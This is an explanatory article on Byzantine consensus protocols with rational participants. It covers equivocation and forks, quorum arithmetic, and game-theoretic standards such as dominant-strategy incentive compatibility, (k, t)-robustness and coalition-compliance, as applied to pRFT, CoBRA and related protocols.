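# When honest participation is a dominant strategy in Byzantine consensus with rational participants

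## Byzantine consensus and participants who follow their interests

Byzantine consensus is the problem of getting a group of computers to agree on one record when some of them may misbehave in any way, for instance by sending contradictory messages to different members. For decades, researchers divided the members into two kinds, those that follow the protocol and those that do not. Later work adds a third kind, the rational participant, which follows the protocol only as long as doing so serves its interests. With such participants, the strongest result a designer can hope for is that honest participation is a dominant strategy, meaning that each of them does at least as well by following the protocol as by doing anything else, whatever the others do.

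### Seven firms and a ledger

Suppose seven firms keep a shared ledger of payments, and each holds a full copy. A customer who owns 10 coins signs two payments, one sending all 10 to a shop and the other sending the same 10 to a friend. Whichever payment comes first in the ledger is valid, and the other is rejected. If each firm records payments as they arrive, three firms may enter the shop's payment first and four the friend's. Some copies would then show that the shop was paid, and others that the friend was. To prevent this, the firms need a consensus protocol, which is a procedure for agreeing on the next entry in the ledger.

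Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes *The Partially Synchronous Model, 33%, and the CAP Principle* (2021) give the usual three requirements for Byzantine consensus. Agreement means that all honest participants end with the same output. Validity means that if every honest participant starts with the same value, that value is the output. Termination, or progress, means that every honest participant eventually outputs something. Without validity, participants could meet the other two requirements by outputting a blank value every time.

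A ledger needs a long run of such decisions, in the same order on every copy. The standard method is for the firms to take turns as leader. Firm 1 proposes the first block (an ordered batch of payments), firm 2 the second, and after firm 7 the turn returns to firm 1. For each block, the firms run a new instance of the one-shot protocol on the leader's proposal and append the result. Roughgarden (2021) proves in *The Dolev-Strong Protocol* that if messages arrive on time, honest copies never disagree about the order, and a payment that reaches at least one honest firm gets in, because that firm will eventually be the leader. Distributed-systems researchers call this repeated problem state machine replication. Others call it atomic broadcast, including Srivastava and Gujar (2024) in *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority*, which introduced the protocol pRFT (practical Rational Fault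 Tolerance).

### A round of voting, and how to cheat in it

The firms decide by signed votes. Each firm has a secret key, and everyone knows the matching public key, so anyone can check who signed a message and nobody can forge a signature. The signature also covers the vote's position. In Cosmos' *Byzantine Consensus Algorithm*, the specification of a protocol that blockchains run, the signed bytes of a vote include its block height and round number, so nobody can pass off an old vote as a new one.

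The quorum is the number of matching votes needed for a decision. Suppose the firms want the system to keep working if two of the seven machines fail. They set the quorum at five, because two failed machines would block every decision if it were any higher.

A round then goes roughly as in Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), a 1999 protocol that Saraswat and Nag (2025) summarise in *SoK*, a survey of fast finality in blockchains. The leader signs a block and sends it to everyone. Each firm checks it and broadcasts a signed vote. A firm that has collected five matching votes knows that no rival block can also collect five in this round, because any two groups of five out of seven share at least three members, at least one of whom is honest and votes only once. It then broadcasts a second signed vote, called a commit, and five matching commits make the block final. If the leader is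 silent or the votes are split, the firms time out and start a new round under the next leader. The second vote is needed because a firm may finalise a block just before the leadership changes, and enough of the others must already hold evidence for that block to keep the new leader from replacing it.

If the leader and two allies cheat, four honest firms remain: A, B, C and D. The leader signs block X, which pays the shop, and sends it to A and B. It also signs block Y, which pays the friend, and sends it to C and D. The three cheats send votes for X to A and B, and votes for Y to C and D. Firm A now counts five votes for X: its own, B's and three from the cheats. Firm C counts five votes for Y in the same way. The cheats then split their commits as they did their votes. A and B finalise X, C and D finalise Y, and the customer has spent the same 10 coins twice.

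This is a fork, and signing two conflicting messages for the same step is called double-signing, or equivocation. Two cheats could not have caused the fork. The most even split of the five honest firms is three and two, so the cheats could bring one side to a quorum of five but the other only to four. The three cheats can also be identified, because once A and C compare their records, they have two incompatible signatures from each cheat. Blockchains use such pairs as evidence for financial penalties, known as slashing.

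The trick fails if A and B hear from C and D before anyone decides, because A and B would see a vote for Y and learn that the leader has proposed two blocks. The cheats therefore need messages between the two halves to be slow, and the network assumptions determine how slow messages can be.

### Three kinds of network

In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a time limit Δ that everyone knows in advance. This assumption is convenient but doubtful on the internet. According to the research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a Δ of ten minutes is probably safe but makes timeouts very long, while with a Δ of a tenth of a second, an ordinary network delay breaks the assumption and participants may fail to agree.

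The opposite extreme is the asynchronous network, where every message eventually arrives but there is no known limit on the delay. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in such a network if even one participant may crash. Randomized protocols get around this result.

Most work on rational participants assumes partial synchrony, which lies between synchrony and asynchrony. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) describes a network that can delay messages without limit until some unknown moment, the global stabilisation time (GST), and delivers them within a delay Δ from then on. A message sent at time x arrives by max(x, GST) + Δ. If Δ is two seconds and an outage ends at minute 40, a message sent at minute 5 arrives at the latest two seconds after minute 40. No signal marks the GST,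 so designers usually require that the ledger never fork, however bad the network, and promise progress only after the GST. Because messages can be delayed until then, the cheats can finish their double vote before A and C exchange any messages.

### The limits on Byzantine participants

Under partial synchrony, a protocol can tolerate t Byzantine participants among n only if t < n/3. Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n=3f in partial synchrony* (2019) gives a short proof using three hypothetical executions, or "worlds".

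With six firms instead of seven, agreement cannot be guaranteed if two may be Byzantine. The six can be divided into pairs A, B and C. In the first case, C is dead, and A and B both start with the value 1. They must eventually decide 1 without C, or they would wait forever. In the second case, A is dead, and B and C both start with 0 and decide 0. In the third case, no firm is dead, but both firms in B are Byzantine, A starts with 1, C starts with 0, and the network delays every message between A and C. B acts toward A as it did in the first case and toward C as it did in the second. A cannot tell a slow C from a dead one, so it decides 1, and C likewise decides 0. Signatures do not help, because B needs only its own.

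Dwork and colleagues also gave protocols that reach this limit, so seven is the smallest group that can withstand two Byzantine members.

Under synchrony, A and C are sure to hear from each other within Δ, so they discover B's double game. With signatures, the usual limit on Byzantine participants rises to fewer than half. In *Brief Announcement*, Abraham, Devadas and colleagues give a ledger protocol of this kind that needs 2t + 1 participants where PBFT needs 3t + 1, so seven firms could withstand three cheats. The limit does not apply if the task is only to spread one designated sender's value consistently, which a protocol that Dolev and Strong published in 1983 does with signatures and synchrony however many participants are Byzantine. But Roughgarden points out that outsiders cannot rely on the ledger once half the participants are Byzantine. A customer who asks every firm for a balance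 and believes the majority gets no reliable answer if half of the firms are lying together.

### Why honest or Byzantine was not enough

All these limits are on the number of Byzantine participants, and they depend on assumptions about why participants misbehave. The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals of the Byzantine army, some of them traitors, who must agree on whether to attack. But early researchers mostly had accidents in mind. Roughgarden's example is a company that runs seven copies of a database on seven of its own machines. A machine may crash or run buggy software whose behaviour nobody can describe in advance, so researchers cautiously allowed for arbitrary behaviour. Both "Byzantine" and "honest" describe what a machine does, whatever its owner intends. When one company owns all seven machines, it is reasonable to bet that at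 most two will go wrong at once.

A bound on the number of Byzantine members is harder to justify with seven owners, because each of them may have a reason to deviate, and it may be the same reason. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues started from this problem in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (2005), which concerns services such as shared backup or file distribution that many independent parties run together without a central authority. If all of these parties can gain by deviating, counting every deviator as Byzantine leaves no believable bound. Clement, Napper and colleagues note in a follow-up, *BAR Games*, that deviating may take no more than downloading a modified program from a website. Ordinary game theory is not enough either, because it assumes that everyone pursues their own interest, and even one broken machine, which has no interest to pursue, can upset its predictions.

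Aiyer and colleagues therefore divided participants into three classes, whose initials form the name of the BAR model. Byzantine participants deviate arbitrarily, whether or not it benefits them. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when deviating would benefit them, and correspond to the honest participants in the older literature. Rational participants deviate if and only if doing so raises their net benefit, which accounts for the resources they use, such as bandwidth and computing, and any penalties they risk. If t of the n participants are Byzantine and k are rational, the remaining n − t − k are honest.

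The paper sets two standards for a protocol in this model. The weaker one requires the protocol's guarantees to hold even when rational participants act in their own interest. The stronger one also requires that every rational participant does best by following the protocol exactly. The paper also describes a working backup service built on the model, meant for groups such as 30 co-workers or 500 students in a dormitory. The prototype backed up 100 megabytes to 10 machines in under four minutes and could recover the data after three of them failed.

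In *BAR Primer*, Clement, Li and colleagues gave the first published worked example of self-interest breaking a good protocol, using Dolev–Strong. In this protocol the leader sends out a signed value, and every participant who learns of it adds a signature and forwards it to everyone who has not yet signed. Forwarding uses bandwidth. Suppose there are seven firms, at most two of them Byzantine, and one rational firm decides to save money. When it is not the leader, it forwards the value to only two others instead of five. When it leads, it sends the value to three others instead of six, which looks safe because at least one of the three is not Byzantine and will pass the value on to everyone. If only one firm does this, nothing goes wrong and it saves some messages, so honest play was not its best choice. But every firm can reason the same way. If all of them shirk, a leader may send its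 value to one sound firm and two Byzantine ones, the sound firm may forward it to the same two, and the Byzantine pair may keep quiet. Then two firms record the leader's value, while three never receive it and record that the leader failed. Agreement fails even though the group contains no more Byzantine members than the protocol allows for.

### Money at stake

Aiyer and colleagues assumed that rational participants in the backup service do not collude. They counted any who did as Byzantine, and they allowed at most (n − 2)/3 Byzantine participants in all. This assumption may be adequate for dormitory backups, because a student gains very little by colluding with others to lose somebody's files.

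A blockchain's record determines who holds its coins, so the participants who vote on it, called validators, can profit from a fork by spending the same coins on both sides. They also have an incentive to share the proceeds with whoever helps. As a result, a ledger can fork even when the number of Byzantine participants is within the classical limit. Suppose that only one of the seven firms in the earlier example is Byzantine, although the protocol tolerates two. It offers two rational firms a cut of a double payment. If they accept, three firms double-sign and the ledger forks. Counting those two as Byzantine from the start would predict the fork but not prevent it, since the group would then be over its limit.

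Money also makes a remedy possible, because a participant who responds to gains will respond to losses too. If each firm has locked up a deposit that it forfeits when somebody produces its two conflicting signatures, double-signing pays only if the firm's cut exceeds the deposit times the chance of getting caught. Srivastava and Gujar work in this setting and let rational and Byzantine participants collude in a coalition of up to k + t. They claim that under partial synchrony their protocol makes honest play dominant when t is below n/4, t + k is below n/2, and rational participants can gain only from forks.

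Honest play is a dominant strategy if it is best for a rational participant whatever the others do, including when enough of them have already agreed to cheat. This is harder to show than a Nash equilibrium, in which each rational participant does best by playing honestly if the other rational participants do too. But a participant that has just received an offer from a coalition has good reason to think that the others will not play honestly.

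## The game and what makes honest play dominant

Srivastava and Gujar model a rational firm's response to a coalition's offer as a game. A game specifies the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoffs from each combination of strategies. Honest play can be dominant in one game and a poor choice in another, even under the same protocol.

### Strategies, outcomes and types

In each round, a rational participant can follow the protocol (the honest strategy), send no messages for a phase or a whole round (abstain), or double-sign. Participants can combine these moves across rounds. For example, a coalition that wants to keep one payment out of the ledger can abstain whenever an honest participant leads. When one of its own members leads, it follows the protocol but leaves the payment out of the block.

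A round can end in four ways: normal running, where the protocol works as designed; no progress, where nobody adds a block; censorship, where blocks go through but none contains the transactions the coalition wants to exclude; or a fork.

The value of an outcome depends on the participant's type, written θ (theta), and on a positive constant α:

| Type | No progress | Censorship | Fork | Normal running |
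|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 3 | α | α | α | 0 |
| θ = 2 | −α | α | α | 0 |
| θ = 1 | −α | −α | α | 0 |
| θ = 0 | −α | −α | −α | 0 |

A type-0 firm loses from every kind of failure. A type-1 firm would like to spend the same coins twice but otherwise needs a working ledger. A type-2 firm can also profit from censorship, perhaps because somebody pays it to block a rival's payments. A type-3 firm gains even if the ledger stops, as the owner of a competing ledger might.

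When rational participants have different types, Srivastava and Gujar treat them all as having the highest type present. Their claim that honest play is dominant in pRFT covers only type 1, so it no longer applies if even one rational participant profits from censorship.

The table simplifies the game considerably. A fork always pays α, regardless of the size of the double payment. Participants earn nothing for voting and pay nothing for bandwidth, so an honest participant in a normal round gets 0. Srivastava and Gujar acknowledge that type-0 participants may be tempted to skip sending or checking messages, but leave that problem to earlier work.

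Payoffs also depend only on the outcome. Read literally, the table gives a type-1 participant α from any fork, even one it did nothing to cause. If the others can fork the ledger without its help, it does best to stay honest, collect α and keep its deposit. When Srivastava and Gujar analyse an older protocol that rewards participants for betraying a coalition, they instead divide the gain among the coalition's members. That seems closer to how a real coalition would work, and it makes joining more attractive.

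### Payoffs over one round and many

The payoff for one round is the expected value of the outcome minus the expected penalty:

u = E[f(σ, θ)] − L × D

Here f(σ, θ) is the table entry for outcome σ and type θ, and L is the deposit. D is 1 if the participant's conduct produces a proof of fraud and 0 otherwise. The outcome is an expectation because a participant cannot be sure what the network and the other participants will do.

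Suppose α is 5 coins, the deposit is 2 coins, and a type-1 participant double-signs with a 60% chance of causing a fork and a 40% chance of stalling the round. The outcome is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 coin on average. If the participant is certain to lose its deposit, its expected payoff is 1 − 2 = −1, so double-signing is not worthwhile. If there is only a 25% chance that the double-signing is proven, its expected payoff is 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so double-signing is worthwhile. Abstaining carries no penalty, because a silent participant looks the same as one whose messages the network has delayed.

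The participant then adds up its payoffs over all rounds, discounting later ones by a factor δ between 0 and 1:

U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + ...

With δ at 0.9, a gain of 3 coins in every round is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 coins today. The formula also subtracts L in every round in which the participant gets caught, but a real validator may have only one deposit to lose. If it could keep gaining 5 coins a round from forks after losing that deposit, the designer would have to weigh the one deposit against gains worth 50 coins today.

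### Equilibrium and dominance

A protocol is Nash incentive compatible if honest play is a Nash equilibrium. That is, for every rational participant i and every strategy π,

Uᵢ(π, others honest) ≤ Uᵢ(honest, others honest).

A protocol is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) if honest play is a dominant strategy. With s₋ᵢ standing for the strategies of the others, the condition is that for every i, every π and every s₋ᵢ,

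Uᵢ(π, s₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(honest, s₋ᵢ).

To see the difference, take the seven firms again, with a quorum of five. One firm is Byzantine and always double-signs, two firms called P and Q are rational, and the other four are honest. A fork needs all three potential cheats. If it succeeds, P and Q split the 10 coins from the double payment and get 5 each. Each of them has a deposit of 2 coins, which it is certain to lose if it double-signs. These are P's payoffs, and Q's are the same with the roles reversed:

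| | Q is honest | Q double-signs |
|---|---|---|
| P is honest | 0 | 0 |
| P double-signs | −2 | 3 |

If Q is honest, P does best to be honest too, since cheating alone only costs it the deposit. Honest play by both is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the protocol is Nash incentive compatible. But if Q double-signs, P gets 3 by joining in and 0 by refusing, so double-signing by both is also a Nash equilibrium, and it leaves each 3 coins better off. A designer who checked only the left-hand column, where Q is honest, would have approved a protocol that two firms could break by coordinating.

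Srivastava and Gujar argue that players are likely to end up in the more profitable equilibrium. They rely on Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an equilibrium that attracts more attention than the others. In their three-player example, every player gets 1 in one equilibrium and 0 in the other, and any player who deviates alone from either one does worse. They conclude that a designer must ensure that the ledger is safe in the worst equilibrium.

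Suppose the protocol limits the size of payments, so that a fork yields 2 coins instead of 10 and each firm's share is 1. Only one entry in the table changes, from 3 to −1, because each firm gains 1 coin and loses a deposit of 2. Honest play is now better for P in both columns, so P no longer needs to guess what Q will do. Without the limit, a deposit of more than 5 coins would have the same effect.

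This is strict dominance, where honest play is better against every combination of the others' strategies. Under weak dominance, it is never worse and is better against at least one combination. If each firm's share of the fork is exactly 2 coins, the entry becomes 0. Honest play is then weakly dominant, but double-signing by both is also a Nash equilibrium, since neither firm gains by switching to honest play. The DSIC formula contains "≤", so this case satisfies it. Srivastava and Gujar's claim that other equilibria do not compete with a dominant-strategy equilibrium is true only when the dominance is strict.

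Ties also occur with Srivastava and Gujar's own payoff table. For example, nine participants with a quorum of seven may include one Byzantine participant and three rational participants of type 1, which is within the limits for which they claim dominance. If these four all abstain, only five votes remain. If one rational participant votes after all, there are six votes, still too few, so it loses α either way. Abstention by all three rational participants is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though a vote never harms its sender here and helps whenever it completes a quorum. There is no obvious reason for rational participants to settle on this equilibrium, but the DSIC condition does not exclude it. Srivastava and Gujar handle ties by assuming that a rational participant deviates only if it gains more than a negligible amount.

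Their formula varies only the strategies of the other rational participants. Since a Byzantine participant may do anything, the inequality must also hold for each of its possible strategies. It does in the modified example, at least as long as the Byzantine firm has no money to hand out. If that firm unexpectedly plays honestly, no fork is possible and P loses its 2 coins by double-signing, whatever Q does.

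### Coalitions and (k, t)-robustness

Even when honest play is dominant, a group may gain by deviating together, because dominance concerns one participant's choice at a time. In the original table, a fork pays each of the two firms 3 coins. If either firm can instead earn 4 coins by staying honest and reporting the other's double-signing, honest play becomes strictly dominant, because it earns 0 rather than −2 when the other firm is honest and 4 rather than 3 when the other firm double-signs. But each firm gets 3 if both double-sign and 0 if both are honest, so they face a prisoner's dilemma, and they would fork the ledger if they could bind themselves to the plan.

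Repeated play can take the place of a binding agreement. Suppose the two firms fork the ledger every round and either of them, if betrayed, never cooperates again. With discount factor δ, betrayal pays 4 coins once, while loyalty pays 3/(1 − δ), which is more when δ exceeds one quarter. So honest play can be dominant in a single round but not over many. Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki (2024), in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, make a similar point about rewards for accusers: a coalition can punish a betrayer by refusing to take it back, which may cost the betrayer more than it earned. For pRFT, Srivastava and Gujar argue that no coalition within the limits can complete a fork, so it would have nothing to share.

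Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) give a condition that deals with groups directly in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*. They call a set of strategies, one for each player, k-resilient if no member of any coalition of up to k players can do better when the coalition deviates and all other players keep to their strategies. A Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1. They deliberately rule out deviations that benefit even one member, because that player may have hijacked the others' machines, or may threaten them or promise to pay them afterwards.

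Resilience assumes that everybody who deviates has something to gain, and Byzantine participants need not. Abraham and colleagues therefore add t-immunity, which means that however a group of up to t players behaves, nobody outside it ends up worse off. They combine the two concerns in (k, t)-robustness. For every coalition C of at most k players, every separate group T of at most t players and every member i of C, with everyone else honest,

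uᵢ(C honest, T does anything) ≥ uᵢ(C deviates, T does the same thing).

The members of C should therefore have no reason to deviate even if they know who the Byzantine participants are and what they will do. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern call this a guarantee of "no regrets" in their 2011 survey, *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*.

In the survey's bargaining example, each person gets 2 if everyone stays. Anyone who leaves gets 1, and anyone who stays after somebody has left gets 0. Staying is k-resilient for any k, because no coalition can improve on 2. But it is not even 1-immune, because a single irrational person who leaves reduces the payoff of everyone who stays to 0. Staying is not dominant either, since anyone who expects someone else to leave does better by leaving too. Resilience therefore does not imply dominance, and the example of the two firms with a reward for reporting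 shows that dominance does not imply resilience.

Robustness does not rule out a second equilibrium, but if k is at least the number of rational participants, none of them can earn more in it than if they all played honestly, given the same Byzantine behavior. The condition does not cover coalitions larger than k.

The main objection is that (k, t)-robustness is often impossible. *A Theory of BAR Games*, by Clement, Napper and colleagues, considers systems that still produce their result if any one participant crashes, where sending a message lowers the sender's utility and at least two participants must communicate directly. It proves that no (k, t)-robust strategy can achieve such a system's purpose if k and t are both above zero. Some participant i must send a message to some participant j. If j is Byzantine and has crashed, i gets the same result without sending the message and is better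 off. Following the protocol is therefore not i's best choice in that case, but robustness requires it to be the best choice against every Byzantine behaviour.

The same argument shows that honest play is not dominant when sending messages lowers a participant's payoff. In practice every vote uses a little bandwidth, and votes sent to a crashed machine waste it. Rational participants undermine the Dolev–Strong protocol by sending fewer messages, but Clement and colleagues show that the protocol is (k, t)-robust if messages don't lower payoffs. Any claim that honest play is dominant in a voting protocol must therefore assume that they don't, or give a reason to ignore the loss. Srivastava and Gujar simply leave it out of the payoffs.

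### Participants who expect the worst

One way around the impossibility is to define a participant's best strategy as the one with the best worst-case result, given that it does not know what the Byzantine members will do. The participant then sends its votes to j, because in the worst case j is alive and a missing vote could be decisive. It no longer weighs the chance of saving a message if j is dead.

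Reynouard and colleagues build their BAR Nash equilibrium on this rule. Each rational participant chooses the strategy with the best worst case over all Byzantine behaviour, while the other rational participants keep to their equilibrium strategies and the honest ones follow the protocol. In symbols, i chooses sᵢ to maximise

min over s_F of uᵢ(s_F, sᵢ, s*, honest),

where s_F is the joint strategy of the Byzantine participants and s* that of the other rational ones.

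An equilibrium of this kind exists in a large class of games. This is an advantage over the older BAR-strong equilibrium, which requires honest play to be both dominant against Byzantine behaviour and safe from coalitions, and rarely exists. A basic BAR Nash equilibrium may hold only for particular numbers of Byzantine and rational participants, and nobody knows these numbers in practice. Reynouard and colleagues therefore define two stronger versions. A locally stable equilibrium survives small changes in the numbers, and a globally stable one holds for all numbers up to set thresholds. They use these to study validators that save effort by not checking blocks. Fines make honest checking locally stable, and fines combined with deliberately planted errors make it globally stable.

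The worst-case rule doesn't protect against coalitions, and it can hide them. In the original table, a fork pays P and Q 3 coins each. The worst thing the Byzantine firm can do after they have double-signed is back out, in which case there is no fork and both lose their deposits. A firm that judges by the worst case therefore uses a payoff of −2 instead of 3 and refuses the offer. The dishonest equilibrium disappears from the analysis only because P assumes that the Byzantine firm will back out. If the Byzantine firm wants a fork, it has every reason to show P that it will follow through.

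The worst-case rule also does not settle which equilibrium will occur. In *An Economic Model of Consensus on Distributed Ledgers* (Halaburda, He and Li, 2021), f of the n participants are Byzantine and the rest are rational. A randomly chosen leader sends a message, the others forward it to each other, and each then decides whether to commit to it by adding it to its own copy of the ledger. A rational participant that commits earns a reward R if all the other rational participants also commit, and pays a penalty c otherwise. If it does not commit, it gets 0.

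For any R and c, this model has an equilibrium in which everybody ignores the messages and nobody ever commits, because committing alone costs c. Honest play therefore cannot be dominant here, since it pays off only if others also play honestly.

Agreement is possible as a second equilibrium if the reward is large enough. The leader is rational with probability (n − f)/n. If the leader is Byzantine, the worst case is that the commitment fails. So committing is worthwhile if

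(n − f)R ≥ fc.

If two of seven participants are Byzantine, the penalty can be at most 2.5 times the reward. If messages may get lost at random, some rational participants will miss the leader's message and must be willing to commit on weaker evidence. This makes the condition at least twice as strict, so the penalty can be at most 1.25 times the reward.

As c grows without limit, only the equilibrium without agreement remains. Raising c does not improve safety the way raising a deposit is expected to, because only a cheat loses a deposit for double-signing, while c falls on participants who committed in good faith and were misled by a Byzantine leader.

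### Ruling out only harmful strategies

The conditions so far concern whether participants follow the protocol exactly, but a ledger's users care mainly that it does not fork and that their payments are included. *CoBRA* (Avarikioti, Neiheiser and colleagues, 2025) starts from these concerns and presents a method for adapting existing blockchain protocols so that, on a synchronous network, they withstand up to a third of validators being Byzantine and another third being rational.

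Their standard, coalition-compliance, starts from the combinations of strategies that fork the ledger or censor a transaction permanently. A validator's strategy is bad if it actively contributes to such a failure in at least one of these combinations. The protocol is coalition-compliant if, for every bad strategy, the validator has another strategy that weakly dominates it and is compatible with a sound ledger. A validator may still gain by departing from the protocol in ways that do no lasting damage.

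Avarikioti and colleagues describe this definition as stronger than an equilibrium concept because it allows for arbitrary collusion. The other validators may indeed collude in any way, but the definition still compares the strategies of one validator at a time. On its own, it therefore has the same weakness as DSIC, because two validators might each prefer compliance and yet both gain from a joint fork. CoBRA closes this gap by limiting the value of the transactions that can become final before everyone has learned of a fork, so that no rational validator can gain more from a fork than the deposit it loses. At the limit the gain and the loss are equal, so CoBRA also depends on the assumption that a validator deviates only for a strictly higher profit.

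The standards compare as follows:

| Standard | Coalitions of rational participants | Byzantine participants | A second equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash incentive compatibility | No protection | No protection, since all others are honest | Possible, and may pay more |
| DSIC | Nobody gains by deviating alone, but a group may gain together | Protection if the condition includes their strategies | Possible only through ties |
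| (k, t)-robustness | No member of a coalition of up to k gains | Protection against anything up to t of them do | Possible, but pays no member of a group of up to k more |
| BAR Nash equilibrium | No protection | Protection judged by the worst case | Possible, and may pay more |
| Coalition-compliance | As for DSIC, but only for strategies that can break the ledger | Protection against any conduct, including bribes within the model | A harmful one is possible only through ties |

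Avarikioti and colleagues chose the weaker requirement because of bribery. Byzantine validators earn participation rewards like other validators and can spend them on bribes. Suppose one of them offers P a coin for every round in which P withholds its vote from blocks containing a certain customer's payment. If P loses less than a coin by doing so, following the protocol exactly is no longer its best strategy. Raising the reward for voting would also give the Byzantine validators more to spend. If honest play had to be best against every Byzantine strategy, it would have to be best against every bribe the Byzantine validators could afford, and Avarikioti and colleagues consider this requirement too strong.

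However, the bribe need not do lasting harm. CoBRA pays rewards only for periods in which at least two-thirds of the validators, which must include some honest ones, have successfully proposed blocks. A briber that keeps blocking honest proposers therefore stops earning and eventually runs out of coins, and the payment goes through. P has profited from deviating, but the customer's payment has only been delayed. Such a protocol can be coalition-compliant without being fully incentive compatible.

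This works only if the briber's money is limited. An adversary that could pay each rational validator more than its deposit would make double-signing profitable again, and coalition-compliance would fail along with the stricter standards. Avarikioti and colleagues therefore assume that Byzantine validators have staked all their coins and have none left to spend, and that rational validators count only gains that the ledger guarantees. They treat a validator that responds to money from outside the ledger as Byzantine. The limit on Byzantine validators is then only as believable as an estimate of how many validators an outsider could bribe, which brings back some of the difficulty that led researchers to separate rational from Byzantine participants.

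## How many faulty and rational participants can be allowed

A coalition can fork a ledger only if it has enough members, however much they stand to gain. The designer sets the minimum number by choosing the quorum size, which also determines how many participants can halt the ledger by staying silent.

### Counting votes

Any two groups of q participants out of n share at least 2q − n members, because their sizes add up to 2q. If the groups vote for conflicting blocks in the same step, every shared member has double-signed, so a fork needs at least 2q − n double-signers.

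Any coalition of 2q − n participants can use the trick that three of the seven firms played on the other four. The coalition splits the 2n − 2q honest participants into two groups of n − q and adds its own 2q − n votes to each, so both groups count q votes.

Stalling is simpler. If n − q + 1 participants stay silent, only q − 1 remain, and no block can reach the quorum.

For the seven firms with a quorum of five, both numbers are three. In a group of 101 they can be far apart:

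| Quorum | Byzantine members it is designed for | Double-signers needed for a fork | Silent members needed for a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 33 | 35 | 34 |
| 76 | 25 | 51 | 26 |
| 81 | 20 | 61 | 21 |

With each vote added to the quorum, a coalition needs two more double-signers to break agreement but one fewer silent member to stall the protocol.

A Byzantine participant may either double-sign or stay silent, so if every deviator counts as Byzantine, a protocol tolerates only the smaller number in its row. The best quorum is then 68, which tolerates 33 Byzantine participants, the classical limit of just under a third.

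A smaller quorum tolerates more silent members but fewer cheating ones. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023) gives the example of a quorum just under five-ninths of the group. The ledger then keeps running with almost four-ninths of the members silent, but about a ninth of them can fork it. With a quorum of half or less, two groups of honest members can finalise different blocks just because messages are slow.

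A large enough coalition can split the honest participants into more than two groups. To finalise m conflicting blocks, it needs at least (mq − n)/(m − 1) members, rounded up. *WIP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh, 2026), a paper on the SNARE protocol, applies this formula to n = 101 participants with a quorum of q = 81. Two branches require 61 members, three require 71 and four require 75. The number of branches matters because someone who spends the same 10 coins on three branches gains 20 coins, compared with 10 on two branches. A deposit that deters a double payment may therefore be too small to deter a triple one.

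All of this assumes that the conflicting blocks come from the same round. A coalition can also try to replace a final block X under the next leader, which PBFT's second vote is meant to prevent. Malkhi, Nayak and Ren (2019) explain in *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that by the time X is final, q participants have locked on it, and the honest ones among them will vote for nothing else until q participants declare that they hold no such lock. These two groups share at least 2q − n members, all of whom must be lying. Replacing X therefore requires at least as many deviators as finalizing conflicting blocks within one round, although these liars have not signed two conflicting messages for the same step.

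Some faster protocols lack this protection. According to Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh, fast protocols with a four-fifths quorum are safe against coalitions of up to about 20% of participants, because a larger coalition can exploit a change of leader. They add one more exchange of votes, also with a four-fifths quorum, which raises the limit to about 60%. With 101 participants, a fork then requires 61 cheating participants instead of 21.

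### Where pRFT's limits come from

Srivastava and Gujar start from the design limit t0, the number of Byzantine participants that a protocol must survive when everyone else is honest. In Claim 1, they state that the quorum must lie between ⌊(n + t0)/2⌋ + 1 and n − t0, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the quorum is above this range, t0 silent participants can stall the ledger. t0 double-signers can fork the ledger if the quorum is below the range, because they can form a quorum with either half of the honest participants.

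With n = 101 and t0 = 25, the quorum can be anything from 64 to 76. With t0 = 33, only 68 works. With t0 = 34, the quorum would have to be at least 68 and at most 67, which is impossible.

Claim 1 concerns Byzantine attacks only. A quorum of 64 is safe from 25 Byzantine participants, but 27 double-signers can fork the ledger, so the Byzantine members would need to recruit just two rational ones. Srivastava and Gujar therefore set pRFT's quorum at the upper end, n − t0. A fork then takes 2(n − t0) − n = n − 2t0 double-signers, and the ledger cannot fork as long as

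k + t + 2t0 < n.

If t0 is below n/4, then 2t0 is below n/2, so 2t0 plus the size of any coalition smaller than n/2 is less than n. pRFT's two limits come from this inequality, and the proof that honest play is dominant also depends on it.

With 101 participants, t0 is 25, the quorum is 76 and the largest permitted coalition is 50. If all 50 double-sign, the most even split of the 51 honest participants is 26 and 25. One side then gets 76 votes and the other gets 75, so the coalition falls one vote short of a second quorum.

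The inequality also allows pairs of limits other than a quarter and a half. With t0 = 20 it allows a coalition of 60, and with t0 = 10 it allows 80. pRFT could not simply adopt these numbers, because its honest participants also finalise a block after receiving "final" messages from more than half of the group. This shortcut is safe only if at least one of the senders must be honest, so the protocol also requires the limit of one half.

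For other protocols, the inequality shows how many Byzantine and rational participants a designer could allow. If t0 equals the actual number of Byzantine participants, the condition becomes n − k − t > 2t, so honest participants must outnumber Byzantine ones by more than two to one, however many rational participants there are. For example, a group of 101 could have 10 Byzantine, 70 rational and only 21 honest members. With a quorum of 91, a fork would take 81 double-signers, one more than the Byzantine and rational members combined. But if the 10 Byzantine members went silent, all 70 rational members would have to vote, or the ledger would stop.

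### Why rational participants must want progress

pRFT has the same weakness in a milder form. With a quorum of 76 and 25 silent Byzantine members, the ledger needs a vote from everybody else. If the rest consists of 51 honest and 25 rational participants, a single rational participant who abstains can stop it.

A type-3 participant has a reason to stall the ledger, but a type-1 participant doesn't, because it loses from a stall. The larger quorum also makes bribery easier. To stall the ledger, 25 Byzantine members must bribe nine other participants if the quorum is 68, but only one if it is 76.

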